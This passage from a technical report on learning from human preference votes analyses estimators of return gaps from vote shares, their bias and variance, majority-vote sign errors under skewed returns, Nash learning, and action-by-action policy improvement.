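This conversion doesn't require the logistic curve. Zhang and Ying also use a Weibull link, which they chose to represent voters who find a difference easier to see when the better trajectory appears first. Under this link, the first trajectory wins with probability p = 2^(−2^(−x)) when its return is higher by x, and the inverse is x = −log₂(−log₂ p). A vote share of 73 percent for the first trajectory gives a gap of 1.14, while a share of 27 percent gives −0.92, so the size of the estimated gap depends on which trajectory comes first.

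### Four pairs of trajectories

Suppose 100 people vote on each of four pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The last column gives the standard error from having only 100 votes per pair.

| Votes for the altered policy | Estimated return gap | Standard error from votes |
|---|---|---|
| 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 40 of 100 | −0.41 | 0.20 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 88 of 100 | 1.99 | 0.31 |

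The average gap is 0.75, which is the estimated value difference.

Pooling the votes before taking log-odds gives a different result, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. The altered policy won 261 of 400 votes, or 65.25 percent, and the log-odds of that share are 0.63. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the expected vote share, but increasing it from 2 to 3 adds only 7. Pooling therefore gives large gaps too little weight. The error is slight when all gaps are small, but when a few are large, the worse policy can even win the pooled vote.

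### More votes or more pairs

The four gaps range from −0.41 to 1.99, with a standard deviation of 1.01. Their average, the estimated value difference, is 0.75 with a standard error of 1.01/√4 = 0.50. This is weak evidence that the altered policy is better at all.

Little of that uncertainty comes from the limited number of votes. The standard error of an estimated log-odds is about 1/√(Mp(1 − p)), which gives the last column of the table. Averaged over four pairs, these errors contribute only 0.12. Even with a million votes on each pair, the standard error of the average would still be 0.49, because four pairs are a small sample of the outputs the two policies can produce. Adding new pairs reduces both kinds of error, while adding votes on the existing pairs reduces only the smaller one.

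### Bias from the curved inverse

A third error remains however many pairs we collect. The log-odds curve gets steeper towards 0 and 1. When p is above 1/2, a fraction that is slightly too high therefore raises the estimated gap by more than a fraction that is too low by the same amount reduces it, so the errors in the gap don't average out even though the errors in the fraction do.

The size of this bias follows from a standard second-order expansion. For a smooth function g, the average of g(p̂) exceeds g(p) by about half the second derivative times the variance of p̂. The second derivative of the log-odds is (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²), and the variance of a fraction of M votes is p(1 − p)/M. This gives

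bias ≈ (2p − 1) / (2Mp(1 − p)).

This is a derivation for this report's example, and Zhang and Ying do not state it. In terms of the true gap x, the expression simplifies to sinh(x)/M, where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The bias is zero when the gap is zero and otherwise exaggerates the gap. For the four pairs above, the biases are 0.012, −0.004, 0.004 and 0.036. Their average, 0.012, is a fortieth of the standard error. With 4,000 such pairs, the standard error would fall to 0.016, but the average bias would still be 0.012.

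Another advantage of comparing two similar policies is that the estimator's biases nearly cancel when the link is symmetric, as the logistic curve is. With such a link, the estimator exaggerates gaps of +x and −x by the same amount in opposite directions. If the policies were identical, both gaps would be equally likely and the biases would cancel exactly.

With 100 votes per pair in the warehouse robot example, the estimator exaggerates a gap of 1.0 by 0.012 on average, which is 40 percent of the 0.030 difference in value between the robot and its altered copy. But when we average the bias, sinh(x)/100, over all pairs the two policies can produce, positive and negative biases largely cancel, leaving only 0.0003, or about 1 percent of the difference in value. This reduction matters because the policy update divides the estimated difference by the small distance μ, which magnifies any bias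 that does not shrink along with μ. The cancellation fails for asymmetric links such as the Weibull.

### Zhang and Ying's error bound

Zhang and Ying's first lemma bounds the error for a single pair. Let L be the steepest slope of σ⁻¹ between Δ and 1 − Δ, and let M be greater than 2. Then the expected absolute error is

E|σ⁻¹(pₙ) − (r(τ₁) − r(τ₀))| ≤ L·√(2 log M / M) + 2H/M².

The proof has four parts:

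1. The true preference probability lies between Δ and 1 − Δ, so trimming never makes the error in the fraction larger.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent votes can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fraction is at most √(log(1/δ)/M).
3. Because the slope of σ⁻¹ is at most L, the error in the gap is at most L times the error in the fraction.
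4. In the remaining cases, which have probability at most δ, the true and estimated gaps still both lie between −H and H, so they differ by at most 2H.

Choosing δ = 1/M² and adding the two contributions gives the bound. The same argument bounds the expected squared error by 2L² log M / M + 4H²/M².

The weak point is L, which for the logistic link grows exponentially with the episode length H. The slope of the inverse link at p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals e^H + 2 + e^(−H) at the edge of the trimmed range. The table shows the effect for 1,000 votes per pair.

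| H | L | Bound on the error | Largest error possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 150 | 17.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 22,028 | 2,589 | 20 |

When H is 5 or more, the bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it is vacuous. At H = 5, bringing the bound down to 1 takes about 600,000 votes per pair. Yet for a pair with a gap of 1, the typical error with 1,000 votes is only 0.07.

The bound is this loose because it combines two worst cases that never happen together. Hoeffding's inequality allows for votes as noisy as coin tosses, which occur at p = 1/2, while L is the slope at the most lopsided p. With the noise and slope taken at the same p, the typical error is 1/√(Mp(1 − p)). Even for a gap of 5, this is 0.39 with 1,000 votes, compared with 17.7 from the lemma.

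Zhang and Ying treat L as a constant in their final convergence rates, so the exponential growth does not appear there. Their proof also uses the lemma to bound the bias, but this bound shrinks only like 1/√M (ignoring the logarithm), while the bias shrinks like 1/M. I would read the lemma as a proof that the error vanishes with enough votes, but I would not use it to decide how many to collect.

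However, the number of votes needed does grow roughly exponentially with the size of the gap. Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, point out that the information one logistic vote carries about a gap falls roughly as e^(−|gap|). When 99.99 percent of people prefer one trajectory, we need many thousands of votes just to see the first dissenter, and without dissenters we cannot tell a gap of 9 from a gap of 12.

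### Trimming at 0.001

In their experiments, Zhang and Ying used episodes of 20 steps. Under the theory, the trim size Δ would be σ(−20), about two in a billion, and a unanimous panel would give an estimated gap of 20. They set Δ to 0.001 instead, which limits every estimated gap to log(999), or about 6.9.

With the usual panel of 1,000 people, this trim changes only unanimous results, because a single dissenting vote already gives a fraction of 0.001 or 0.999. The trim keeps any single pair from dominating the average, but it also cuts off the largest gaps. If one trajectory is really better by 12, the estimate will be about 6.9, so the method undervalues a policy whose advantage comes from rare, very large successes.

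The same trim works badly for small panels. If nine of ten people prefer a trajectory, the estimated gap is 2.2, and if the tenth agrees, it jumps to 6.9. When the true gap is 1, all ten prefer the better trajectory 4.4 percent of the time, and these cases account for almost a quarter of the average estimate. A sensible trim depends on the number of votes. When Chayti and colleagues tested an estimator of this kind, they set Δ to 1/(2M), or half a vote, so a unanimous panel of ten gives an estimated gap of 2.9.

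### No fixed number of votes is enough

No formula can remove the bias for every p when the number of votes M is fixed. An estimator assigns a number to each possible vote count k, and its expected value is the sum of these numbers weighted by the probabilities of the counts. Each probability is a constant times p^k(1 − p)^(M−k), so the expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most M. A polynomial stays finite as p approaches 1, but the log-odds go to infinity, so the two cannot be equal for every p.

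van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, met the same obstacle when they fitted models of human behaviour by simulation. They needed the logarithm of the probability that a model reproduces a person's response. The obvious estimate, the logarithm of the fraction of successful simulations, has infinite bias, because there is always some chance of no success at all. Adding one to both the number of successes and the number of simulations makes the estimate finite, but it remains biased.

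For log-odds, the usual correction adds half a vote to each side. If k of M people prefer the first trajectory, the estimate becomes

log[(k + 1/2) / (M − k + 1/2)].

Adding a votes to each side shifts the estimate by about −a(2p − 1)/(Mp(1 − p)). When a = 1/2, this shift exactly cancels the second-order bias derived above. Adding half a vote to each side also keeps the estimate finite when everyone agrees, so no separate trim is needed. The next table compares this method with trimming at 0.001. Each average is computed over all possible vote counts.

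| True gap | Votes | Average estimate, trimmed at 0.001 | Average estimate, half a vote added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.02 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 100 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

The correction requires no extra votes and removes nearly all the bias, except when votes are few and the gap is large. With ten votes, the estimate cannot exceed log(21) ≈ 3.04, so the average estimate for a true gap of 3 must be below 3.

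### Asking until the answer changes

An exactly unbiased estimate requires a random number of votes. For the logistic link, Chayti and colleagues propose asking new people about the same pair until someone disagrees with the first voter. If the first K votes agree and the next one does not, the size of the estimated gap is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and its sign follows the first vote. For example, if three people prefer the altered policy's trajectory and the fourth does not, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83.

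The proof is short. The term 1/m enters the sum with a plus sign if the first m votes all favour the altered policy, which has probability p^m, and with a minus sign if they all go against it, which has probability (1 − p)^m. The expected estimate is therefore

Σₘ [p^m − (1 − p)^m]/m = −log(1 − p) + log p = log(p/(1 − p)),

because Σ p^m/m is the series for −log(1 − p). Different coefficients do the same for the probit and Cauchy links. Since each pair's gap is then unbiased, so is the average over pairs of trajectories, and the value difference has no bias left to magnify.

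The average number of votes is 1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p. That is 3 for a gap of 0, 4.1 for a gap of 1 and 21 for a gap of 3, but about 22,000 for a gap of 10. In one of Chayti and colleagues' simulations, the simulated voters were so precise that each estimate took about 30,000 comparisons. The budget of 200,000 comparisons allowed seven updates, and the result did not improve. Moving the parameters a smaller distance shrank the gaps and solved the problem there. This helps less in reinforcement learning, because luck alone can produce a large gap between two runs of the same policy. Limiting the number of votes would stop large gaps from using so many comparisons but would bring back some bias.

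They also describe a variant that stops early at random and gives the later terms more weight to compensate. In their simulations, it used about 70 percent as many comparisons and had a mean squared estimate about 10 percent larger. However, it occasionally produces extreme values.

Another way is to estimate log p and log(1 − p) separately and subtract. Inverse binomial sampling, van Opheusden and colleagues' method, estimates log p by collecting votes until the first one in favour. If this takes K votes, the estimate is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or 0 if K = 1. We can estimate log(1 − p) in the same way by collecting fresh votes until the first one against. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) generalises this by waiting for r votes in favour and then, with new voters, for r votes against. For r of at least 2, the variance stays below 1/(r − 5/4) whatever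 p is, and the average number of votes is r/(p(1 − p)).

For a pair with a true gap of 1, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Average votes | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes, half a vote added to each side | 5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Ask until the answer changes | 4.1 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Wait for one vote each way, separately | 5.1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Mendo's method with r = 10 | 51 | 1 | at most 0.34 |

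By Wolfowitz's bound, an unbiased estimator's variance times its average number of votes is at least 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5.1 here. This product is 8.4 if we ask until the answer changes, 6.3 if we wait for one vote each way, and at most 5.8 with Mendo's method. Mendo's guarantee is useful when we care about one particular pair. A value difference usually doesn't need that much precision, because the variation between pairs will be much larger than the error in each pair's estimate.

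Of the methods in the table, only the one that uses ten times as many votes has a smaller error on a single pair than the biased estimator with five votes. If every pair had a gap of 1, we would have to average about 470 pairs to reduce the random error to the size of the bias. Chayti and colleagues also found no practical advantage from removing the bias, although their convergence proofs depend on removing it. On a regression task with simulated comparisons, the trimmed estimator reached a final loss of 0.509, while their two algorithms with the unbiased estimator reached 0.503 and 0.518.

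Random stopping also complicates collecting votes from people. A panel can vote on a pair all at once, but with random stopping, each answer has to come in before we know whether to ask another person. The votes also have to be independent, and asking the same person again will mostly produce the same answer, which would lengthen the run of agreement and inflate the estimate.

### Dividing a budget of votes

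Let s² be the variance of the true return gaps from pair to pair, and let w be the average of 1/(p(1 − p)). The variance of the estimated value difference is then approximately

(s² + w/M) / N.

For the four pairs above, s² is about 0.96 and w about 5.7. The two sources of error are equal at M = w/s², which is about 6 votes per pair. Beyond that, most of the remaining error comes from having too few pairs. Four pairs give only a rough idea of s², but they show what is at stake:

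| Pairs | Votes per pair | Total votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.06 |

The accuracy of the last row depends on how well its bias is corrected. With ten votes per pair and fractions trimmed at 0.001, the average estimate would be too high by about 0.37, half the true difference. Adding half a vote to each side reduces the bias to about −0.02.

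Zhang and Ying's experiments used 1,000 pairs with 1,000 votes each, or a million votes per update. If their gaps had varied as in this example, using 100 votes per pair would have cut the number of votes by 90 percent and raised the standard error by less than 3 percent.

More votes per pair are useful when returns vary little. For the warehouse robot and its altered copy, s² is only 0.18 and w is 4.2, so vote noise is the larger error until each pair has about 24 votes. More votes per pair are also useful when trajectories are expensive. If producing a pair costs as much as c votes, the variance for a given budget is smallest at M = √(cw/s²). With c = 20, this is about 11 votes per pair in the four-pair example and 22 for the robot. In a simulator, c may be close to zero, and bias then limits how few votes each pair can have. On a physical robot, where someone has to reset the boxes after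 every run, it can be worth asking many people about each pair.

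## Finding only which policy is better when the link function is unknown

When the link function is unknown, we cannot calculate the size of the return gap between two trajectories from the vote share, but we can still tell that the one most voters prefer has the higher return. Zhang and Ying's Sign-SZPO therefore estimates only the sign of the value difference between a policy and an altered copy, which is enough to decide whether to move the parameters in the direction just tried or the opposite one.

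### Counting votes

The procedure is a majority vote. Both policies run until there are N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch. For each pair, a judge (a person or an AI model) picks the better batch, and the policy with more wins counts as the better one. With D = 1, the judge compares single trajectories. The model of the vote is the same as before, except that the link function now acts on the average return r̄ of a batch:

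P(batch 1 preferred to batch 0) = σ(r̄₁ − r̄₀).

The link function σ must be strictly increasing and symmetric, which means σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). The logistic and probit links qualify, but the Weibull link from the previous section does not. Under the Weibull link, the trajectory shown first has a 70.7 percent chance of winning when it is better by 1, and a 25 percent chance when it is worse by 1. If two identical policies produced these two gaps equally often, the policy shown first would win only 47.9 percent of votes, and with enough votes the other policy would look better. Showing each pair in random order fixes this, because a trajectory that is better by x then wins with probability [σ(x) + 1 − σ(−x)]/2, which is symmetric for any σ.

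Careless voting does less harm. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) works out which voting errors matter for agents that learn only from comparisons. If a quarter of all votes flip at random, the expected winner stays the same, but the expected margin of victory halves, so a majority vote needs about four times as many votes to be equally reliable.

The majority vote discards the size of the difference. In the previous section, votes on four pairs of trajectories gave an estimated value difference of 0.75. The majority vote keeps only the plus sign, which would be the same for a difference of 0.001. It also ignores the size of each pair's return gap, so the sign itself can be wrong.

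### A better policy that loses the vote

Zhang and Ying show this with a two-step problem. The first policy always earns 1. The second earns 2 with probability ε and otherwise gambles, winning 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. The gamble earns 1 on average, so the second policy has value 2ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + ε, which is ε more than the first.

| Outcome of the second policy | Probability | Return gap | Chance of winning a logistic vote |
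|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 | ε | +1 | 0.731 |
| Gamble pays 5 | 0.2(1 − ε) | +4 | 0.982 |
| Gamble pays 0 | 0.8(1 − ε) | −1 | 0.269 |

A perfectly sharp judge always picks the trajectory with the higher return. This judge prefers the second policy's trajectory with probability

ε + 0.2(1 − ε) = 0.2 + 0.8ε,

which is below one half unless ε exceeds 0.375. For logistic voters, the probability is 0.412 + 0.320ε, and the better policy wins only if ε exceeds 0.277.

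At ε = 0.1, the better policy wins 28 percent of the sharp judge's votes and 44.4 percent of the logistic votes, so collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to favour the worse policy. After 1,000 logistic votes, the probability that it does is above 99.9 percent.

If we know the link function and have enough votes on each pair, we can convert each pair's vote share back into a return gap before averaging. The average gap is then

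ε × 1 + 0.2(1 − ε) × 4 + 0.8(1 − ε) × (−1) = ε,

which is exactly the value difference. The majority vote pools all the pairs and so gives large gaps too little weight, as in the previous section. Here, a gap of +4 lifts the expected vote share 48 points above one half, while a gap of −1 lowers it by 23 points. The ratio is 2.1 instead of 4, too small to make up for a gamble that loses four times as often as it wins. The conversion relies on noise in the votes, so it fails too with a perfectly sharp judge.

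### Rare wins and rare disasters

The gamble's skew causes the problem. Zhang and Ying point out that if the gamble gave 2 or 0 with equal probability, its average would still be 1, but the sharp judge would prefer the second policy with probability 0.5(1 + ε), which is above one half for every positive ε.

Skew in the other direction makes a dangerous policy look good. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. The second action averages −1.1 but wins 90 percent of comparisons. The same mistake occurred without votes when Yu tested a common training method that uses the numerical rewards but rescales them within each group of attempts. It chose the worse action in all 20 runs.

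Even knowing the link function does little to prevent a sign error here. With logistic voters, a gap of −20 is far too large to measure. Trimming vote shares at 0.001 turns it into −6.9, so the estimated value difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6.9 = +0.21, while the true difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

Comparing two very similar policies does not remove the error either. Suppose the gamble pays 5 with probability 0.25, for an average of 1.25, and the current policy chooses between the gamble and a sure 1 with equal probability. An altered copy that gambles 52 percent of the time has an average payoff 0.005 higher, but the sharp judge prefers its trajectory with probability 0.495, counting ties as half a win. Halving the change in the policy halves both the payoff difference and the win rate's distance from 0.5, so the judge still favors the worse policy. Yu shows why this happens in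 a one-step problem: an update based on comparisons follows the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, and that gradient can point away from higher value.

These examples all assume that people judge the outcome, unlike the regret voters of Knox and colleagues, who ignore luck. In the two-step problem, the sure 2 is the best action, and the sure 1 and the gamble both fall short of it by 1 on average. Regret voters would therefore be indifferent between the sure 1 and the gamble, and the better policy's vote share would be 0.5 + 0.231ε, which is always above one half. But they would have to know the gamble's odds, and a person watching a robot usually doesn't know them.

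### How large a difference the vote can detect

Zhang and Ying define a quantity, distinguishability, for the value difference above which the vote is reliable. Let ς(x) = σ(x) − 1/2 be the amount by which a return gap of x moves the preference probability away from one half. The distinguishability ε\*_D is the smallest ε such that, for any two policies in the problem with V(π₁) − V(π₀) ≥ ε,

E[ς(r̄₁ − r̄₀)] ≥ ½ ς((V(π₁) − V(π₀))/2).

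(They write "maximum" instead of "smallest", but their proof uses the smallest.) The expectation is over the batches that the two policies produce. The condition requires the better policy to win by a certain margin, so it is stricter than a bare majority. In the two-step problem with logistic votes and D = 1, the better policy wins a majority when ε exceeds 0.277 but meets the condition only when ε exceeds 0.344.

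Larger batches reduce ε\*_D because the average return of a batch gets closer to the policy's value. In the proof, let g be the value difference, let Δ be r̄₁ − r̄₀, and let q be the probability that Δ falls below g/2.

1. If Δ is at least g/2, then ς(Δ) is at least ς(g/2), because the link function increases. Otherwise ς(Δ) is at least −1/2, because no probability is below zero. So E[ς(Δ)] ≥ (1 − q)ς(g/2) − q/2.
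2. Returns lie between 0 and H, so Hoeffding's inequality gives q ≤ exp(−Dg²/(8H²)).
3. Let ε₀ = (4H/√D) · √(2 log(2/ς(H/√D))). If g ≥ ε₀, then q is at most 1/4 and q/2 is at most a quarter of ς(g/2).
4. Therefore E[ς(Δ)] ≥ ¾ς(g/2) − ¼ς(g/2) = ½ς(g/2), which is the required margin.

So ε\*_D is at most ε₀, which is of order H/√D up to logarithmic factors. Because the logarithm grows slowly with D, we need slightly more than four times as many trajectories in each batch to halve the smallest difference that the vote is guaranteed to detect.

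The bound has to hold for the worst pair of policies in any problem, so it can be very loose for a particular pair. For logistic votes and returns between 0 and 5, as in the two-step problem, it gives 4.7 for batches of 100 and 0.64 for batches of 10,000. Yet with batches of ten, the better policy in that problem wins a majority when ε exceeds about 0.008 with logistic votes, or about 0.04 with a sharp judge.

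### Sharp judges and gradual ones

With a linear link, ε\*_D is zero even for single trajectories. The average of a linear function equals the function of the average, so E[ς(Δ)] = ς(g), and the better policy always has the higher expected vote share. The majority vote works here because each return gap affects the expected vote share in proportion to its size.

The drawback is that a linear link cannot be steep. Its slope is at most 1/(2H), because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 for every gap from −H to H. The next table compares three judges on the two-step problem and on the warehouse robot, whose altered copy is better by 0.030. The linear judge's link rises from 0 at a gap of −5 to 1 at a gap of +5. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee the right sign with 95 percent confidence.

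| Judge | Two-step problem, ε = 0.1: votes for the better policy | Robot: votes for the better policy | Robot: comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly sharp | 28.0% | 53.6% | 1,100 |
| Logistic | 44.4% | 50.7% | 28,000 |
| Linear | 51.0% | 50.3% | 165,000 |

The sharp judge is by far the most efficient for the robot but also by far the most misleading in the two-step problem. Zhang and Ying describe this trade-off, in which a link function closer to a step function reduces the noise in the majority vote but can increase ε\*_D.

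The trade-off matters when several people vote on each pair. Zhang and Ying suggest first taking the majority vote within each panel, which acts like a single, less noisy judge. In the two-step problem, this raises the threshold from 0.277 to 0.348 with panels of five logistic voters, and to 0.375 with very large panels. Counting all five votes separately leaves it at 0.277, so counting separately is safer when returns may be skewed.

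One can also learn from the votes without fixing the link function or reducing the votes to a sign. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes that preferences depend on the two responses only through a single number computed from the policy, but does not restrict how the vote depends on that number. The method learns the policy directly. Its theory starts from a reward objective that limits how far the policy moves from a reference, and requires the policy class to contain the solution, so the method is closer to DPO than to comparing a policy with an altered copy of itself.

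### Can a person compare batches?

According to the theory, D should be as large as possible. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not accurately add up the returns of a large batch, so they also recommend keeping D small. With D = 10 and clips of 30 seconds, a person must watch ten minutes of clips and mentally compare two averages for each vote.

People may also judge batches by which one usually goes better instead of by average return, which would defeat the purpose of using batches. In the two-step problem with a small ε, a typical batch of ten from the better policy contains about eight returns of 0 and two of 5, while every return in the other batch is 1. The averages are about equal, but someone who asks which batch usually goes better will prefer the second, just as in single comparisons. Nobody has tested how people actually judge batches. Zhang and Ying simulated the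 votes and used D = 1 throughout. An AI judge could take in more trajectories at once, but it would also have to weigh rare outcomes correctly.

Even perfect averaging does not make a small difference easier to see. In this model, the link function acts on the average return, and near zero the logistic curve has slope 1/4. A value difference of 0.01 therefore moves the expected vote share by only about 0.0025, whether each batch contains one trajectory or a hundred. If δ is the distance of the expected share from one half, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority to exp(−2Nδ²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

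N = log(20)/(2 × 0.0025²) ≈ 240,000 comparisons.

With batches of ten, the judges would have to watch 4.8 million trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 108,000 comparisons. Knowing the link function would not lower this number, because votes on nearly even pairs would be just as noisy. Estimating the full difference to the same confidence therefore takes at least 108,000 votes too. Both counts assume that the mean vote follows the slope. If skewed returns push the better policy's expected share of votes below one half, no number of comparisons is enough to identify it as better.

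### The policy people prefer most often

Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the goal. If the better policy is by definition the one people prefer more often, then the majority vote estimates exactly the right thing and the two-step problem contains no mistake. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

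π\* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preferred one wins. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The definition does not involve returns or a link function. Votes also measure win rates directly. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that estimating a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent does not require the Bradley–Terry model.

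The two goals agree when some policy can guarantee the best possible outcome, because that policy has the highest value and, with an increasing link function, no other policy is preferred to it. They can differ when no policy can guarantee that outcome. For example, the gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.25 has a higher value than a sure 1, but the sharp judge prefers the sure 1 three times out of four.

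A restriction on the policy can also introduce chance. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2, with votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Without restrictions, always giving the second response produces both the highest average reward and the highest win rate. If the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, the highest average reward is 0.73, which comes from giving the first two responses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Always giving the third response is also allowed, and it has an average reward of only 0.69 but wins 50 of 99 comparisons against that mixture.

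Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, identify a case in which the goals always agree, which is when the strength of each preference equals the difference in reward. The strength of the preference for A over C must then equal the strength for A over B plus the strength for B over C. A linear link has this additive property, which is also why it makes ε\*_D zero.

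Nash learning can also handle preferences that form a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a link function rules out such cycles. This is true for single trajectories but not for policies, as Xu and colleagues showed. Munos and colleagues describe three policies that draw their outcomes evenly from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. All three average 5, but if the judge always prefers the higher outcome, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A learner that always switched to the policy that beats its current one would cycle through the three forever without raising its average outcome. If every outcome of the second policy were raised by 0.9, it would have a higher average than the first but would still lose to it.

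Zhang and Ying object that Nash learning ignores the reward structure and usually produces pessimistic policies far from the highest return, with no bound on the loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, do provide a bound for one-step choices among users who disagree. Each user assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1 and votes by a logistic curve with sharpness β. With enough votes, the Nash policy achieves at least a fraction

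(2/β) · (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β))

of the highest possible average utility. This is 92 percent for β = 1 and 39 percent for β = 5, so the guarantee weakens as voters become sharper. If each user casts only one vote, no method can guarantee more when there are many options.

The worst case resembles the two-step problem, but with differences between people in place of luck. A small group values one option highly, and a large group slightly prefers all the others. The group sizes are such that every pair of options splits the vote evenly, even though the small group's favourite has an average utility 2.5 times that of any other option when β = 5. Larger batches would not help, because the variation is between people.

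The choice between the two goals depends on whether rare outcomes should count in proportion to how good or bad they are. The policy that most people prefer is a reasonable target for a matter of taste, such as the style of a summary, but it can be the wrong target for a robot that usually saves a little time and occasionally causes a serious accident.

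## Improving a policy by comparing actions in each state

When a task has finitely many states and actions, an agent can improve its policy one state at a time. The policy is then a table that lists an action for each state and step. To compare actions a and a′ in state s under the current policy π:

1. Start the agent in s, let it take a, and then let it follow π until the episode ends.
2. Return the agent to s, let it take a′, and again let it follow π to the end.
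3. Ask a person to compare the two resulting segments.
4. Repeat with new runs until the votes clearly favour one action, and enter that action in the table.

The average difference in return between the segments is Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), the local value difference between the two actions. Neither segment benefits from a better starting state, since both start in the same one, and voters don't have to guess what happens next because both run to the end of the episode.

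### Learning a ranking of actions

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) described an early version of this idea, preference-based approximate policy iteration, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) gave a longer account in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*. The method samples states and compares pairs of actions in each by taking each action and then following the current policy, repeating this several times. Every clear preference becomes a training example. For each pair of actions, a classifier learns to predict from a state's features which action is better. The new policy takes the action with the highest total score across the classifiers, and the procedure repeats with this policy.

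The method it builds on learned only from states in which one action was clearly better than all the others. With many similar actions, that seldom happens. Fürnkranz and colleagues counted how many of the sampled states each method could use in two standard control tasks:

| Task | Actions | States with a clear best action | States with at least one clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 3 | 59% | 74% |
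| Balancing a pole | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Driving out of a valley | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Driving out of a valley | 9 | 15% | 54% |

When more actions were available, the preference-based method learned an adequate policy far more often than the older method. The preferences came from statistical tests on numerical returns, so the experiment shows the benefit of partial rankings but provides no evidence about human votes.

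A second experiment, in a simulation of chemotherapy, used no numerical returns. Earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues considered that number arbitrary and instead ranked survival above death. If the patient survived under both treatments, one counted as better only if it was at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity; otherwise the two were incomparable. For each pair of doses in a state, they simulated ten pairs of treatments and kept a preference only if one dose gave the better result significantly more often. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than four constant-dose policies and a random policy.

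Fürnkranz and colleagues left open the question of when local preferences between actions lead to the best policy overall. A short identity is enough to answer it if the preferences reflect expected returns.

### The performance-difference identity

Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one. Then

V(π′) − V(π) = Σₕ E[Aₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the sum runs over the H steps of an episode. The states sₕ and actions aₕ come from running the new policy, but the advantage Aₕ is measured under the old one. It is the expected gain from taking aₕ at step h and then going back to π.

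To prove this, let Wₕ be the value of following π′ for the first h steps and π for the rest, so W₀ is the value of the old policy and W_H that of the new one. The policies behind Wₕ and Wₕ₋₁ differ only at step h, and both follow π′ before it, so Wₕ − Wₕ₋₁ is the average advantage of the new policy's action at that step. Adding these differences over all steps gives the identity.

If the new policy changes a single action, in one state at one step, the value rises by the advantage of that action times the probability of reaching the state at that step. If it changes many actions at once, the value cannot fall as long as every new action has an advantage of at least zero. The agent can keep the old action wherever the votes are inconclusive, because doing so adds zero to the change in value. If some new actions are worse than the old ones by up to η, the total loss is at most Hη.

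If no action in any state has a positive advantage, every term is zero or negative for every possible π′, so no better policy exists. Comparing actions in every state therefore leads to the best policy overall, whereas gradient methods are guaranteed only to reach a stationary point.

### A robot with a battery

Suppose a robot works for three steps, and its battery, which starts charged, is always either charged or low. A charged robot can sprint, which earns a reward of 1 and always drains the battery, or cruise, which earns 0.7 and drains the battery with probability 0.2. A robot with a low battery can keep working, which earns 0.3, or recharge, which earns nothing and leaves it charged for the next step.

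The current policy always sprints when charged and keeps working when low, so its value is 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. The table compares each of its choices with the alternative, using the current policy for all later actions in both cases.

| Step and battery | Current action | Alternative | Advantage of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, charged | sprint, 1.60 | cruise, 1.86 | +0.26 |
| 2, charged | sprint, 1.30 | cruise, 1.56 | +0.26 |
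| 2, low | keep working, 0.60 | recharge, 1.00 | +0.40 |
| 3, charged | sprint, 1.00 | cruise, 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 3, low | keep working, 0.30 | recharge, 0.00 | −0.30 |

The robot adopts the three alternatives with positive advantages. It now cruises at step 1, so it is still charged at step 2 with probability 0.8. By the identity, its value rises by

0.26 + (0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.548,

from 1.6 to 2.148, which is the highest value possible in this task. If we had averaged over the states that the old policy visits, we would have predicted a gain of 0.26 + 0.40 = 0.66, because the old policy always has a low battery at step 2.

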